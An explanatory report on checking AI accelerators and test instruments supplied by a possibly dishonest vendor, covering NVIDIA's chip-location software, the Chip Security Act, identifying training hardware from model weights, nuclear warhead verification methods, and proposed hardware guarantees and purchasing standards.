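In December 2025, NVIDIA announced software for monitoring large groups of GPUs, which it described as an optional service that customers would install themselves. An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers run by NVIDIA, about as precisely as other internet-based services can (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*).

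The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server collects data and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. The program's source code is public, and NVIDIA says the program can't change the server's settings. The service uses attestation to check each GPU's integrity daily or on request, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets monitoring without attestation.

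On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, so that American export officials can audit which chips the providers have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

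The site checks matter because a smuggler can switch off the software or never install it. A missing report doesn't show where a chip went, but it gives an inspector a reason to ask to see the chip. Relying on NVIDIA is also a weakness if the auditor doubts the company, which controls the chip's keys, the servers that measure the delay and the service that issues the verdict. Export officials could reduce this dependence by running their own servers at known locations and timing the replies themselves, although they would still need NVIDIA's certificates to identify each chip.

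### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that the bill would allow site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The bill would help officials find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off.

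In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements for such checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

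NVIDIA now tells regulators that its Fleet Intelligence product can verify where chips are, so some form of location check is clearly feasible. This is better evidence than Foster's account, which would be weak by itself because he wants the bill to pass. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't show whether the check works against a determined smuggler.

The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had agreed two days earlier to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

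### Identifying chips from a model's weights

In November 2026, a small research group called Unemployment Labs published a way to identify the type of chip behind an AI model without help from the chip's vendor or owner. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, needed only the model's published weights.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. On a GPU, thousands of threads share this work. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has, and it affects where each number ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes an example in which one thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 threads share the work, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40.

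Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some almost unchanged, such as those reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these nearly unchanged numbers. The layouts differ between NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips because Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version.

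The search pointed to Blackwell chips for six models released since April 2026 by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States doesn't allow NVIDIA to export these chips to China without a licence. With so many combinations, some would match fairly well by luck, but DePue estimated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The weakest of the six matches was 49 above it.

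He also tested the result on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A Hopper H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers.

To validate the method, the group applied it to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Its results matched the disclosures every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. This is a good result, but 24 successes out of 24 are still compatible with an error rate of up to 12%, by the formula behind the rule of three. The developers also had no apparent reason to disguise their hardware.

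The method has several limits:

- It works only on models with published weights, and it depends on the software that created them.
- It identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers. A developer could create these on one chip and train the model on another.
- It can't tell apart chips with the same layout. The H100 and H200 look identical, although the United States has let NVIDIA sell only the H200 to China.
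- An AMD chip with some of its units switched off can imitate the Blackwell layout. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

The weights also contain no information about location. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the export rules. The companies could have rented the chips in another country, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* understood to be legal at the time.

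Outsiders can repeat this analysis with the published weights and a rented GPU, whereas they can't audit a Fleet Intelligence result without NVIDIA's cooperation. But the method probably worked so well because nobody expected it. Now that it is public, a developer can hide the hardware by creating the starting numbers on an ordinary processor or overwriting the unused ones before publishing the model.

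## Inspection regimes and purchasing standards

Nuclear weapons inspectors face a harder version of the buyer's problem, because the country they inspect may insist on supplying the detector. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some warheads, and each wants to confirm that the other's are real. A detector can measure radiation from the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in every warhead, but detailed measurements would also reveal the warhead's secret design.

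Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which are detector systems that analyse the radiation internally and show only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe two demands on such a device:

- The host, which owns the warhead, must know that the device leaks no secrets. Specialists call this certification.
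- The inspector must know that the device reports truthfully, with no hidden switch that lets the host choose the result. Specialists call this authentication.

Either demand is fairly easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard because whoever last had the device in private could have altered it. An inspector could hide a recorder in it. A host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Glaser puts it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). Ordinary commercial equipment doesn't solve the problem if the host buys and stores it before the inspection. For the same reason, a meter made by another company but delivered in the GPU vendor's crate is not independent until the buyer has checked it.

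### Joint design, shared custody and old processors

One remedy is for both sides to design the device together, with open circuit diagrams and software. Each side can then put its own seal on the case, so that neither can open it unnoticed, and they can store the device where both can watch it. The inspector can also test it with a radioactive source of known strength as an independent reference.

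Custody of inspection equipment is hard to share equally. Under New START, the arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while an inspector watched. The host also stored it between inspections. This protected the host's secrets but gave the host more opportunities to tamper with the equipment.

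Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had yet satisfied both sides. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics, and noted that all existing prototypes relied on fairly complex hardware or software. Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit, so an inspector can know what every transistor should do.

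An old processor also makes sabotage less plausible. Nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planned a hidden switch for a warhead detector that didn't exist yet. The computer also has little room for hidden software, and the whole detector program takes about 4,000 bytes.

The prototype counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the counts with those from a trusted reference item:

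χ<sup>2</sup> = sum of (M − T)<sup>2</sup> / T over the 12 ranges

M is the count from the item under test, and T is the count from the reference. A range where T is 10,000 and M is 10,200 adds 4 to the total. Random variation alone should give a total of about 12, and the researchers set the limit at 100. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then 150 times with a weak caesium source added, and the program clearly distinguished the two.

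The test shows that the old computer is fast enough, but it does not yet show that two rival governments would trust it. It used laboratory sources instead of warheads, and the computer needed two new circuit boards, one with a modern power supply module. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a chip is old or X-ray it and compare it with the known circuit.

A buyer of accelerators could use a very simple processor, such as the 6502, to compare firmware hashes or record readings from a power meter, but it would be far too slow to check large matrix multiplications. The two billion operations in the earlier example would take the 6502 more than half an hour even if it completed one per clock cycle, and it needs many cycles for each.

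### Choosing instruments at random

A detector that has measured a warhead may contain secrets, so the host won't want the inspector to take it away and examine it. To avoid this conflict, the host supplies several identical copies, and the inspector randomly chooses one to use and others to take apart.

Suppose a vendor supplies 10 instruments. The buyer examines 5 at random and uses one of the remaining 5, also chosen at random. Assume the examination always detects rigging. If the vendor has rigged one instrument, it escapes examination half the time, and the buyer then picks it one time in five. The vendor therefore succeeds 10% of the time.

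Rigging a second instrument makes the buyer more likely to pick a rigged one, but also makes the examination more likely to find one. The chance that both escape examination is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. If both escape, the buyer picks one of them 40% of the time, so the vendor succeeds only 8.9% of the time overall.

| Instruments rigged | Buyer uses a rigged one undetected | Examination finds rigging |
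|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 100% |

If the buyer examines five of ten instruments, the vendor's best choice is to rig one, with a 50% risk of exposure and a 10% chance of success. Examining more than five wouldn't lower the chance of success, because it equals the chance of picking the one rigged instrument out of ten. Asking for 20 instruments and examining 10 would lower it to 5%. But if the buyer examined only one of the ten, the vendor could rig five and succeed 28% of the time.

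These figures all depend on how well the examination detects rigging. If it never does, the vendor can rig all ten instruments and always succeed. If it has an independent 30% chance of detecting each rigged instrument, the vendor does best by rigging five, and succeeds 24% of the time. But if examiners miss a trick in one instrument, they will probably miss it in identical copies too. If their method has a 30% chance of revealing the trick in every copy, and otherwise reveals it in none, a vendor who rigs all ten succeeds 70% of the time. An examination that relies on the vendor's own service software may be close to useless against a dishonest vendor.

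Random selection is worth the trouble when an examination destroys the instrument, takes a long time or has to happen away from the site. The car manufacturer doesn't need random selection for calibration charts, because it can measure every chart with a good ruler.

### A warhead test that records no secrets

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder to trust. Their alternative, published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

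The test compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. It uses bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to rig. The steps are:

1. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with bubbles, forming a "negative" of the reference warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both warheads into the detectors.
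4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector should show about the same total.

In one simulation, the expected total was 5,000. Suppose 1,000 neutrons would register behind a dense part of the reference warhead and 3,500 behind a thinner part. The host preloads 4,000 bubbles behind the dense part and 1,500 behind the thinner one, so both totals are about 5,000. The inspector sees a uniform picture and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 1,500 neutrons through the dense part would produce a total of 5,500 there. Random variation is only about 70, so the difference would stand out.

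A cheating host could preload one set of detectors to match the fake. This works only if the inspector happens to put that set behind the fake, which has a probability of 1/2. The host's chance of passing five rounds, with new detectors each time, is 1/32, or about 3%. The inspector's confidence is then about 97%, which Glaser (2015) rounds to 95%.

The inspector still has to check the detectors. If they didn't respond to neutrons and the host had preloaded them all with 5,000 bubbles, any object would pass. Testing a random selection with a neutron source of known strength would expose this.

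The reference warhead also comes from the host. Kütt and Glaser suggest choosing one at random from a missile or other delivery system while inspectors watch. To be reasonably sure of supplying a fake, the host would have to arm much of its force with fakes. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that researchers later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects.

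### Proposals for checking AI chips between rival states

Researchers have proposed similar inspections for a future international agreement on AI, under which states would check each other's use of accelerators. Much of the technology these inspections need doesn't exist yet.

In their July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues consider a case in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all help a government deceive the inspectors. The designer's specifications, reference values and keys are then all vendor instruments, and the researchers suggest a replacement or a safeguard for each:

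- **Specifications.** A designer could understate a chip's speed. If a chip does twice as many calculations per second as its data sheet claims, its owner can declare all the work on the data sheet and secretly do as much again. Inspectors could compare the chip with known ones for an approximate answer. For a precise one, they could take chips apart to count the operations they perform per clock tick, and measure the clock speed separately.
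- **Reference values.** The two sides could create these together by simulating a correct start-up on a system they both trust.
- **Keys.** The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, so inspectors would need a way to cancel its keys.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of chips to look for hidden circuits. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and removing them one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and photographing all the layers at once, which would be faster but destroy more chips. As with any comparison against a layout, the inspectors would still have to establish that the design itself has no backdoors.

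Replacing chips that turn out to be insecure could be expensive. Four million NVIDIA H100s, roughly the number of data centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The researchers therefore also propose attaching separate monitoring devices to existing chips. A device that only records data or power use can be much simpler than an accelerator, and inspectors can buy it from a supplier they trust.

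*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor. This "guarantee processor" would check claims about the accelerator's work and could block work that breaks agreed rules. Its design would be open so every country could examine it.

An open design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. The second method works like repeating a calculation on another vendor's hardware. It protects against one dishonest manufacturer but not against a flaw in a design that all three share.

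Under the production rules in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Chips would go to test sites at random, so that a saboteur couldn't steer altered ones to a corrupt site. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of at least one landing in this sample would be:

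1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 63%

The sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered device only if the saboteur altered about 3,000. If only ten were altered, the sample would miss them all 99% of the time. This is a serious limit because, according to the same proposal, stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one device. The proposal therefore adds cameras and inspectors in the factories, tamper-evident packaging, and random allocation of finished devices to customers.

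*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets cost targets from a rough guess at how much extra AI developers would accept paying: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. Building the protection into new accelerators and waiting for them to replace older ones would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding separate parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but the protection would be easier to bypass.

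Chip companies may also resist. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince these companies to give up performance for security. Inspections could require them to disclose valuable designs.

### What purchasing standards require

A company buying servers has no treaty to rely on, but it can write inspection rights into its contract. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that organisations can adopt, includes several that apply to purchases:

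- The contract should state the acceptance criteria.
- The developer should test the product, provide evidence of the results and correct any flaws.
- The buyer should assess the product before selecting, accepting or updating it. Its own staff or an independent outside body can do this, with methods such as X-rays, stress tests and attempts to break in.
- The buyer should inspect chosen parts for tampering, either at random, at set intervals or when something looks suspicious, such as a change in packaging.

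These measures specify who carries out an assessment but not who made the instruments. A buyer's own engineers could satisfy the third by running the vendor's diagnostic. The second makes the vendor responsible for both the test and the evidence, which is reasonable for finding accidental defects but gives weak protection against a dishonest vendor.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to protect the most valuable AI models from attackers with the resources of a major state, including budgets of up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that worked with AI companies and security specialists, and no law requires anyone to follow it.

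The draft tells buyers to assess a sample of accelerators before accepting them and to confirm three things:

1. The accelerator prevents the host computer from reading protected memory.
2. Its attestation produces valid signatures.
3. It rejects firmware without a valid signature.

The buyer can run the first and third tests without the vendor's diagnostics, by writing a program that tries to read the protected memory and by changing one bit of a firmware file and trying to install it. The second test still depends on the vendor's keys and certificates. The guidance on sampling gives no sample size and doesn't address who made the test instruments. All three tests concern security, so an accelerator that multiplies incorrectly could pass them.

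Elsewhere, the draft requires every encrypted link between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. A buyer could apply the same rule to test instruments, but NIST's catalogue warns that a greater variety of products adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues also accept that the market sometimes offers too few suppliers, and recommend other safeguards in that case.

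Timing is another obstacle, because chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they start manufacturing it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise buyers to state their requirements years in advance. An AI company ordering 100,000 accelerators may be able to influence a design at that stage, but the car manufacturer, with 320, will have to choose from what is on sale.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on manufacturers. Most of the Act's duties are due to apply from December 2027. A company that sells a product with digital elements must exercise due diligence when it builds in other companies' components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. For the car manufacturer's servers, this duty falls on the server maker. If the car manufacturer began selling its scratch detector to other factories, it would have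 to check the cameras and other components itself. The duty doesn't specify whose instruments a company must use, so it doesn't rule out evidence from the component's own vendor.

Governments have also published advice for buyers of AI systems. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* explains that the guidance treats hardware as one of six parts of the supply chain and is meant to help buyers decide what to ask vendors and what to require of them. Buyers could also ask who made the test instruments.

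*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a NIST draft, notes that NIST's voluntary security publications have often become part of what regulators expect. In September 2026, NIST recommended using procurement requirements and standardised testing to improve hardware security. Either could easily include a requirement to disclose the origin of test instruments.

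Even without such a rule, the car manufacturer's next contract could require the vendor to name the maker of every instrument used to produce its test results and to state what each instrument was last checked against. The contract could also let the manufacturer pick units at random, test them with its own equipment, and delay acceptance until someone has explained any disagreement with the vendor's results. An accredited laboratory's report, a S.A.F.E. review or a platform certificate could supply some of the evidence, but the contract should specify which units and firmware versions each must cover.
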